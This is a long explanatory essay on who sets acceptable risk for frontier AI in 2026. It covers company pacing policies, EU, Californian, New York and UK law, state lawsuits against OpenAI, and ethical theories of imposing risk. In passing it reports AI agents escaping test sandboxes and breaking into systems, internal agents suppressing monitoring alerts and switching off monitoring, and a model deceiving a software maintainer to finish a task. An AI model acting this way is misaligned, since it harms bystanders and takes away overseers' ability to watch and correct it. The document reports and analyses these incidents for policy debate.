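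*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI might advance, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be this small because rivals keep working and a single training run is only part of Anthropic's research.

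The 14-day wait may matter more, because it recurs with each new model, while the training delay happens only once. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). Research continues during each wait, though, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend heavily on the forecasting model's assumptions, and are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

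In August, Anthropic had distinguished between slowing down within a company and slowing the whole industry. Six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next model harder to steal, and so reduce the residual risk from that model, even if the delay slows the rest of the industry by only a few days. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how large that reduction would be.

Critics wanted a much larger slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a halt infeasible and undesirable, arguing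 that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that AI will bring great benefits.

Amodei also wrote that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but that the right choices "can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. Amodei gave no number for "very small", which matters because he is one of the two people who approve Anthropic's risk reports.

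Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. The company had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it did so in November. The same discretion had allowed it to skip the UK institute. Outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the policy, and they cannot force another delay if the next model needs one.

### Whether practice follows the documents

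A reader can't tell from a company's framework alone whether the company follows it. Some evidence comes from companies' own admissions. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may have improved the tests, but it also shows that a company can loosen its own deadlines after missing one.

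More serious gaps occur in work further from the sign-off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its models' break-ins. A risk report that describes a monitoring system accurately can still understate the risk if people ignore the system's alerts.

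Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that companies often run models internally with safeguards off, and that published evaluations may not represent how those models are used. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, adds that Chan linked this to recent incidents without citing a specific case. Outsiders can't easily test Chan's concern because the relevant records belong to the companies.

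Vague wording makes compliance even harder to check. An auditor can establish whether a report came out within six months, but can hardly judge whether a company "considered" a pause seriously enough. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which goes further than most developers' commitments. But Anthropic says the review will cover procedure, not outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the right two people approved a risk report without asking whether the risk was worth taking.

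## The law: what it requires and whom it lets decide

Most AI laws let the developer decide what risk is acceptable, and mainly require it to describe its method and report certain accidents. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the residual risk of some systems to be "judged to be acceptable", and a Code of Practice adds detail for the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mostly about transparency. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is an exception, because Parliament itself chose how safe a self-driving car must be. Courts can also judge a company's risk-taking afterwards, and California and Florida have asked them to do so in lawsuits against OpenAI.

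| Rule | Standard | Who applies it first | Who can overrule | Voice for bystanders or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027) | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | The provider | National regulators | Anyone can complain to a regulator |
| EU AI Act, real-world tests (since August 2026) | Informed consent and reversible results | The provider, with a regulator's approval | The regulator | Participants can refuse; bystanders can only complain |
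| EU Code of Practice (since August 2025) | The developer's own risk tiers, with a safety margin | The developer | The European Commission | Little, apart from independent experts |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The developer's own framework | The developer | Nobody before release; the Attorney General can sue later | Anyone can report an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer's own framework | The developer | Nobody before release; the state can sue later | Little |
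| UK Automated Vehicles Act (full scheme planned for 2027) | At least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | The government, when a company applies | The government can suspend or withdraw permission | Ministers must consult road users' groups |

### Who judges under Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI that helps choose job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products like medical devices. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then reduce them until both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable".

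Although that phrase doesn't specify who judges the risk, in practice the provider does. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the provider also certifies its own compliance. Outside certifiers check some biometric systems and many regulated products. A national regulator can later order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that still endangers people, even if the system complies with the Act.

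The Act also does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set in advance. This stops them from choosing a limit after seeing the results, but they can still choose a lenient one.

Technical standards were meant to fill in much of the detail, and a main reason for postponing these duties was that the standards were late. Article 9 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, no provider has yet had to defend an Article 9 judgement to a regulator.

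### The case against "as far as possible"

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution. For example, if one safeguard on a hiring tool cost €100,000 and prevented 1,000 unfair rejections a year, and a second cost €10 million and prevented one more, the draft, read literally, would have required both.

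European law had already used this wording for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk it removed. A revised standard then ruled out economic considerations in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document, and companies went on weighing costs without showing their reasoning to the people meant to check it.

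Providers also had to take account of the "state of the art", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected would determine in practice when providers could stop reducing risk. For medical devices, the term meant something close to current good industry practice. If it means the same for AI, leading companies set the standard and can lower it. Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI.

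Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness. Courts in negligence cases commonly consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much less useful it would make the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but it would destroy most of the value of driving. Under the same test, a provider shouldn't sell a system that remains too dangerous for the good it does, even after the provider has taken every feasible precaution.

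They acknowledged the serious objection that this approach asks engineers to weigh other people's rights against costs to their employer, which wants to sell the product. Under a strict rule, companies at least cannot use cost as an excuse. In response, they proposed tilting the test towards caution, for example by using the ALARP principle. They also wanted regulators to guide these judgements and affected groups to contribute to them, because technical standards bodies consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights.

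The reasonableness half of their proposal covers what a provider should weigh, and the civic input half affects whose valuation counts. A company could apply the four factors carefully and still give little weight to harms to people who aren't its customers.

The final Act partly accommodated them. It replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", the European Parliament's wording, and limited the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It also calls for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. However, lawmakers dropped the Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable and its instruction to weigh precautions against the system's benefits.

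The Parliament's draft of Article 9 called for involving experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but the final text mentions this only in the preamble, which guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the "technically feasible" standard would work only if other provisions softened it. Some of those provisions survived, so a provider can argue that cost matters, but the Act does not clearly specify how much.

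### Consent to real-world tests

Articles 60 and 61 cover testing a high-risk system on real people before it goes on sale, for instance by using a new hiring tool on actual applicants. The provider must send a test plan to the national regulator and get its approval. In most countries the provider can go ahead if the regulator hasn't replied within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six months.

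Participants must give informed consent after learning the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If asking for consent would make a police test impossible, the police can proceed without it if the test does not harm participants and their data is deleted afterwards.

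These are the strictest consent rules in the AI laws discussed here, but they protect only people who take part. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July was not taking part in AISI's test, so even a rule like this would have given them no right to refuse. Articles 60 and 61 would not have covered the 2026 break-ins anyway, because they apply to planned trials of particular high-risk uses. The hacking tests were laboratory evaluations of general-purpose models, and the Act exempts most testing before release. That exemption makes sense for tests that stay in the laboratory, but several of the hacking tests did not stay there.

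### The Code of Practice

Models such as GPT-6 and Claude come under a separate part of the AI Act. Since August 2025, that part has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

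Signatories must define in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, dividing the risk into measurable tiers and allowing a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. They promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. If they haven't, they must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

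That is firmer than the wording of most company frameworks, but it leaves the same gap, because a company can comply without stating how many deaths or break-ins a year it would accept. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk.

The European Commission can overrule a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangers. However, the developer decides first and holds most of the evidence.

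### California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they review their safeguards before release, and how they use outside assessors.

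The law sets no limit on the risk that the framework may allow. If a company promised little, it would be easier to make it keep that promise than to make it promise more. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to comply still matters, because it lets the state enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary policy. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

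Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
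- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. That threshold is very high compared with the kind of accident that happened in 2026. An agent could break into 100 companies and do $9 million of damage to each without reaching it.

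Xinhua reported that the agents in the Hugging Face attack got into five customer datasets. The attack fell outside the first three categories because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The California Legislature attached the exclusion only to the fourth category, and only for an evaluation designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply, and that agents that escaped their isolation had subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a barrier isn't the same as deceiving the people who built it, and that the attack didn't show a higher risk of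 catastrophe. The wording allows both arguments, and the developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported.

Coverage under the law would have made little difference to what the public learned in July. OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it, well within the law's 15-day deadline. Reports under the law are also exempt from public-records requests. The office will instead publish anonymised totals, with the first annual report due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. California does require hacked companies to reveal data breaches. KQED points out that a victim can therefore be required to make a public disclosure when the developer of the attacking model is not.

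A broader reporting duty would have mattered more for incidents that OpenAI didn't announce, including the warning signs in May and June. It could also help with problems in internal use, where the exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply. According to the lawsuit described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If those agents deceived OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the incident would seem to belong in the fourth category.

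Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office must review only those reports that come from developers. A developer cannot punish its safety staff for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will matter elsewhere. New York has already copied much of the law.

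### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly set a standard for acceptable risk. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have first decided whether a risk was unreasonable, but the state could have challenged that decision in court.

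Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. CalMatters (2025) cited a report that lawmakers would substantially rewrite the bill, largely to match California's language. The amendments, passed in 2026, removed the ban. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

New York is stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. But because New York's definitions now largely follow California's, an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable there either.

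### A standard set by Parliament

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must be designed to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

The first requirement is stricter than the comparison used for Waymo's crash rates, which is with all local drivers. A fleet could be safer than the average local driver and still be less safe than a careful and competent one. The second requirement covers the total effect on everyone, so it also protects pedestrians and cyclists who never chose to travel in a self-driving car.

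A company that wants to put such a vehicle on the road must apply to the government for authorisation, which the government can later suspend or withdraw. Before finalising the principles, the transport secretary must consult organisations that represent road users, road safety and the industry, and must put the principles before Parliament. Bystanders therefore have a collective say in the standard, but no individual pedestrian can refuse the risk.

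Officials will still have to turn "careful and competent", which sets no numerical limit, into tests. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so the standard has not yet been applied to a difficult case. But a minister who authorises a vehicle will have to explain how it meets a standard that elected politicians chose, whereas an AI developer in California has to meet only the standard it sets for itself.

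This would be harder to copy for general-purpose AI. Driving is one activity with a long record of human performance, whereas a chatbot may write code in one conversation and discuss suicide in the next, and no single profession provides a baseline for both. Legislators could still set standards for particular uses, such as how reliably a chatbot must direct a suicidal teenager to help.

### California's suit against OpenAI

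California sued OpenAI on 16 November under two broader laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public-nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares, which might allow the state to act for people who have no contract with OpenAI.

In a complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure, and that OpenAI's agents have carried out similar attacks elsewhere, including on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

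In one passage about bystanders, the state argues that people and organisations that use the internet shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. On this view, OpenAI imposed the risk on others, regardless of what its own framework allowed.

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted one violation per entity for each of the 80 alleged losses of control, the penalties would total $400,000. But courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation, and a million of those would cost each entity $2.5 billion. The orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could require specific precautions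 before OpenAI runs such tests again.

According to Boone, OpenAI defends itself by citing the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Its complaint about being singled out is a weak defence of the tests, because a common practice can still be careless. The complaint is stronger as a point about fairness, although the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with its laws.

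If the case goes to trial, a judge will decide it without a jury. In nuisance cases, California courts ask whether the seriousness of the harm outweighs the social benefit of the conduct. The judge could therefore make a version of the judgement that Article 9 leaves to the provider. The small amount of known damage may help OpenAI, unless the judge gives weight to what nearly happened or could happen next.

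### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT, a product already in public use. The state attorney general's office announced the case in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and made children addicted. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

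Several of these claims would require a decision about acceptable risk. Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective because its dangers outweigh its benefits to ordinary consumers and the public. It also argues that the product is less safe than a consumer would expect, and that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot. The last argument may be the easiest to prove, because Florida would need to show only that a reasonable change to the design would have reduced the harm, without weighing all the good and harm that ChatGPT does.

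Florida's complaint also attacks OpenAI's reasons for releasing models early. It quotes Altman telling an audience in 2025 that companies learn to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida replies that the stakes were not low for people who were hurt. Altman's argument has some merit, since public use reveals faults that tests miss, but early release exposes today's users to risk partly for the sake of later ones.

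Florida has demanded a jury trial in its case against OpenAI. If the case reaches a jury, ordinary residents would decide whether ChatGPT's risks were worth its benefits, which would give the public a more direct say than any of the AI laws does. The state also wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the risks or collecting young children's data without a parent's consent.

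By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. Juries in different states could reach different conclusions about the same product, and they would see the evidence only years after OpenAI decided to release it. Much of Florida's case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. A verdict could compensate people for that model's harms, but only a court order about future conduct would directly affect the risks of its successors.

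## Ethical arguments about imposing risk on others

A test can be legal and still wrong the people it endangers. The AI laws gave the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive no right to refuse, but that doesn't settle whether AISI was entitled to put the maintainer at risk. Philosophers give four main answers to when one party may expose another to a risk: when the benefits outweigh the harms, when the person exposed consents, when the exposure is part of a fair exchange of risks, or when principles that nobody could reasonably reject allow it.

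### Costs and benefits

Most professional risk analysts consider a risk acceptable if the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total expected harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sets out the usual argument for this rule before criticising it (Hansson 2004, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*). If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, requiring seat belts will save about 100 lives a year, because chance variations even out over many accidents.

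Differences between expected and actual deaths don't average out in a single rare decision. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people comes to 0.05 expected deaths, and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person comes to 0.1. Someone who chooses between them once can't know which will kill fewer people. A government could still reduce total deaths by choosing the option with fewer expected deaths in a large group of such decisions, but no group is large enough to average out a nuclear war.

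The main objection is that the people who lose may not be the people who gain. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so the rule favours sending him. Hansson argues that a rational manager might refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person. Similarly, a whole country may profit from a polluting factory while the people living near it bear all the damage to health and get a small share of the money.

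Defenders of always choosing the option with the larger net gain can argue that most people win from some decisions and lose from others, so most end up better off overall. This is a good argument when the losses fall on different people each time, but it doesn't help a factory's neighbours if they lose every year. Defenders can also argue that the winners can compensate the losers, but this helps the neighbours only if somebody actually pays them.

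### Consent

If nobody may endanger other people without their agreement, a polluter's neighbours can refuse the pollution. But applied strictly, the rule also lets anyone in a town forbid everyone else to drive there. The drivers could in turn forbid that person to heat a house with coal. Hansson expects the result to be a "society of stalemates".

If people have a right not to be put at risk, almost any action could violate it. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two solutions, one of which is that a risk violates a person's rights only above some threshold, perhaps one in a million. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised an objection to this idea in 1974. People who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they need a reason to set a minimum for probabilities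 when they set none for certain harms. Small risks also add up. If a thousand companies each impose a one-in-a-million risk, the total risk is about one in a thousand.

The alternative is to accept that a right against risk can sometimes be overridden. That is more plausible, but someone then has to decide when, and can no longer do so by asking whether people consented.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two versions. John Rawls thought people would make the worst position in society as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they would know the odds of landing in each position and choose the best average prospect. Harsanyi's people might accept a factory that Rawls's people would refuse. Harsanyi's reasoning also underlies the earlier argument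 that pedestrians have reason to prefer the safer fleet of cars, since they don't know whom it will hit.

### Fair exchange

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, but he allows people to impose the same risk on one another when everyone exposed benefits from the arrangement. A stranger's car trip does nothing for the person it puts at risk, but she gains if everyone may drive, herself included. Requiring each separate risk to benefit her would therefore ban driving. Hansson also rejects justifying a risk only by its benefit to somebody else, because that would let a majority exploit a few.

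People also exchange different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while using a product from a distant factory whose neighbours buy from the factory near her. Hansson therefore widens the rule to allow exposing a person to a risk as part of any social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The wider rule would still let a society give its lower class all the dangerous jobs and leave those workers only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires fairness. A person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits her.

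Under the cost-benefit rule, a company must show that the risk is worth taking. Hansson would also require the company to show why a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, should have to bear it.

The weak point of Hansson's rule is the word "system". A polluter could say that its neighbours benefit from industrial society as a whole, with its hospitals, roads and wages, and almost any single risk would then pass. If the system covers only one factory, the rule forbids a great deal that most people want. Some people also face risks that they don't impose in return. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, observes that this is true of pedestrians who never drive. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and suggests that a fair system might have to remove or compensate for some inequalities. Under a stricter reading, polluters would have to identify what the exposed group gets in return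 and how it reaches them.

### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, the view that people should act on principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and small complaints from many people don't add up to outweigh one grave complaint. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Under contractualism, this would be wrong because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as Bob's.

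Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's complaint when harm is only possible. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be hurt. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint depends on the risk they face beforehand, which is too small to outweigh the loss of air travel. Other contractualists judge complaints ex post, by the harm that will foreseeably happen. Somebody will be severely injured, and that person's complaint outweighs any traveller's complaint about losing a trip.

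The ex post view can seem far too strict. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) presents an example by the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if the second were used, so the ex post view favours the first. A parent thinking only of their own child would probably choose the second, and the ex ante view favours the same choice. Scanlon, who had judged by outcomes, later changed his position and credited Frick.

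Rüger replies with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes and permanently disfigure the 25 people in them. If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists on both sides would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the others. The ex ante view now favours letting the person in the weak box die, though the only change is that nobody can see who is in it.

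*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective chance of harm, but not because we don't know who will be harmed. On that view, the person in the weak box would keep a full complaint. Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist.

Compensation narrows the dispute between the ex ante and ex post views. In Endörfer's example, an Amish farmer named Jeb loses an arm to falling debris. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who is hit, so a strict ex ante view gives Jeb no reason to insist on the larger payment. Endörfer finds this callous. If victims do receive full compensation, the ex post view can also allow flights, which makes it seem less restrictive. But money can't compensate the dead, so the two views still disagree about fatal risks.

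### New technology as an experiment on society

These answers are hard to apply when nobody knows the odds or who will bear the harm. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Early on, its makers can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. Releasing such a technology is therefore an experiment on society, and van de Poel wants its makers to run it as one, by starting small and learning from mistakes.

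He doesn't think individual consent can govern these experiments, because the makers often can't identify everyone affected, each of those people would have a veto, and nobody yet has the information needed to give informed consent. He instead adapts the principles behind medical research codes into 16 conditions. Seven aim to prevent harm, for example by exhausting other ways of learning first, monitoring, increasing the scale gradually and being willing to stop. The rest cover social benefit, clear responsibilities, the rights of the people exposed and fairness. Approval by a democratically legitimate body replaces each person's consent, and the conditions on fairness and withdrawal are meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people.

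The approach works best when early mistakes are small and visible, but some of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for months, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. The conditions don't set a limit on acceptable harm, but an ethics committee can check whether they are met. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turned them into procedures for trials of AI in schools. Researchers would begin with small controlled tests before moving on to larger field trials, with stricter rules once the AI takes over decisions from the teacher. By the same reasoning, an agent that works unsupervised for days should face the strictest rules.

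### The maintainer's case

AISI's July test showed that a leading model would deceive strangers, including the maintainer, to complete a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this knowledge was worth £1 million to society and that the open connection carried a 1% chance of £10 million in damage. The expected loss is £100,000, so the test has an expected net gain of £900,000 and easily passes the cost-benefit rule.

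AISI could also have run the test in a closed imitation of the internet. If that had cost £20,000 and produced 95% of the knowledge, the net gain would have been £930,000, and the closed test would have been the better choice under the same rule. With only 80% of the knowledge, the net gain would have been £780,000, and the open test would have been better. The result depends on how much knowledge testers lose by giving up realism, which nobody has measured.

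The maintainer had not consented. AISI couldn't have asked everyone with a GitHub account, but it could have asked a few software projects to volunteer and confined its agents to those. The paralysis problem is a strong objection to requiring consent for driving, which millions of people do every day, but a much weaker objection to requiring it for a planned exercise by a single institute.

The maintainer does benefit from research that makes AI agents safer, because people who look after widely used software are likely targets for those agents. It is less clear that the exchange was fair. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. AISI made the decision and gained the knowledge it wanted, while Anthropic learned about a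 fault in its model. The maintainer bore the risk and had no say. Paying volunteer projects would have made the exchange fairer.

Contractualists would disagree about the test. On the ex ante view, any one developer had only a tiny chance beforehand that an agent would pick their project, so none had a strong complaint unless AISI could have learned the same things at lower risk. On the ex post view, the answer depends on what AISI could foresee, and Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain to happen to at least one person. In July AISI had never seen an agent target a real person. If it repeated the exercise unchanged, at a rate of one affected run in 12, another unsanctioned action in 122 runs would be almost certain. Serious damage would still be less likely, but AISI could no longer call an attack on a stranger unexpected, and anyone hurt by one would have a strong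 claim to compensation.

Van de Poel's conditions expose more specific failures:

| Condition | AISI's July test |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Later simulations taught researchers a good deal without endangering anyone |
| Monitoring | AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, but the test had no monitoring of its own |
| Containing risk as far as reasonably possible | AISI used finer controls on internet access in its other tests, but not in this one |
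| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | AISI answers to an elected government, but its agents could reach people in any country |
| Informing people and letting them withdraw | The maintainer didn't know there was a test |
| Reversing or compensating harm | The maintainer never accepted the code, and GitHub helped to clean up |

On every account, AISI should have cut off internet access if it could have learned nearly as much from a closed test. The accounts lead to different conclusions only if the knowledge required the open internet. In that case, a cost-benefit analyst could approve the test, but someone who requires consent would still insist on volunteers.

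### Whether experts should set the level

One view is that experts should apply these arguments, because lay people misjudge risk. Many people fear a rare, dramatic danger more than a common, dull one. If a government spends £10 million to save one life from a frightening danger when the same money would save ten lives elsewhere, nine more people die because of that misjudgment. Experts could avoid such losses by applying one standard to railways, chemicals and AI.

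Hansson argues in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) that experts should investigate the facts and the options and leave the decision to the political process. Experts tend to compare what they can count, such as deaths and money, and leave out harms such as social isolation. Lay people who object to a small risk may understand how small it is and object because someone else is imposing it on them.

Experts can also be wrong. Suppose they put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but one in a hundred such estimates is badly wrong, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of error. So a member of the public who worries more than the experts do may be reasoning well.

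Failing to find harm does not show that a risk is acceptable. Hansson estimates that even sensitive studies of common fatal diseases can miss an increase in lifetime risk as large as one in 100. People usually propose limits of one in 100,000 or one in a million for acceptable fatal risks, which are at least a thousand times lower.

Values also affect which facts people treat as settled. Hansson describes checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because much more now depends on his being right. Anthropic and Irregular's belief that their test environments were offline might have been enough for a harmless test, but testing a skilled hacking agent called for a second check.

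The case for letting experts decide is strongest on matters of fact. A virologist can judge better than a voter whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and a public that sets a risk limit without knowing its downsides may choose badly. But the virologist doesn't know better than a voter how many deaths the model's benefits are worth. If people who know the figures would still spend more to protect strangers than to protect volunteers, they aren't making an error that an expert could correct.

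### The less careful rival

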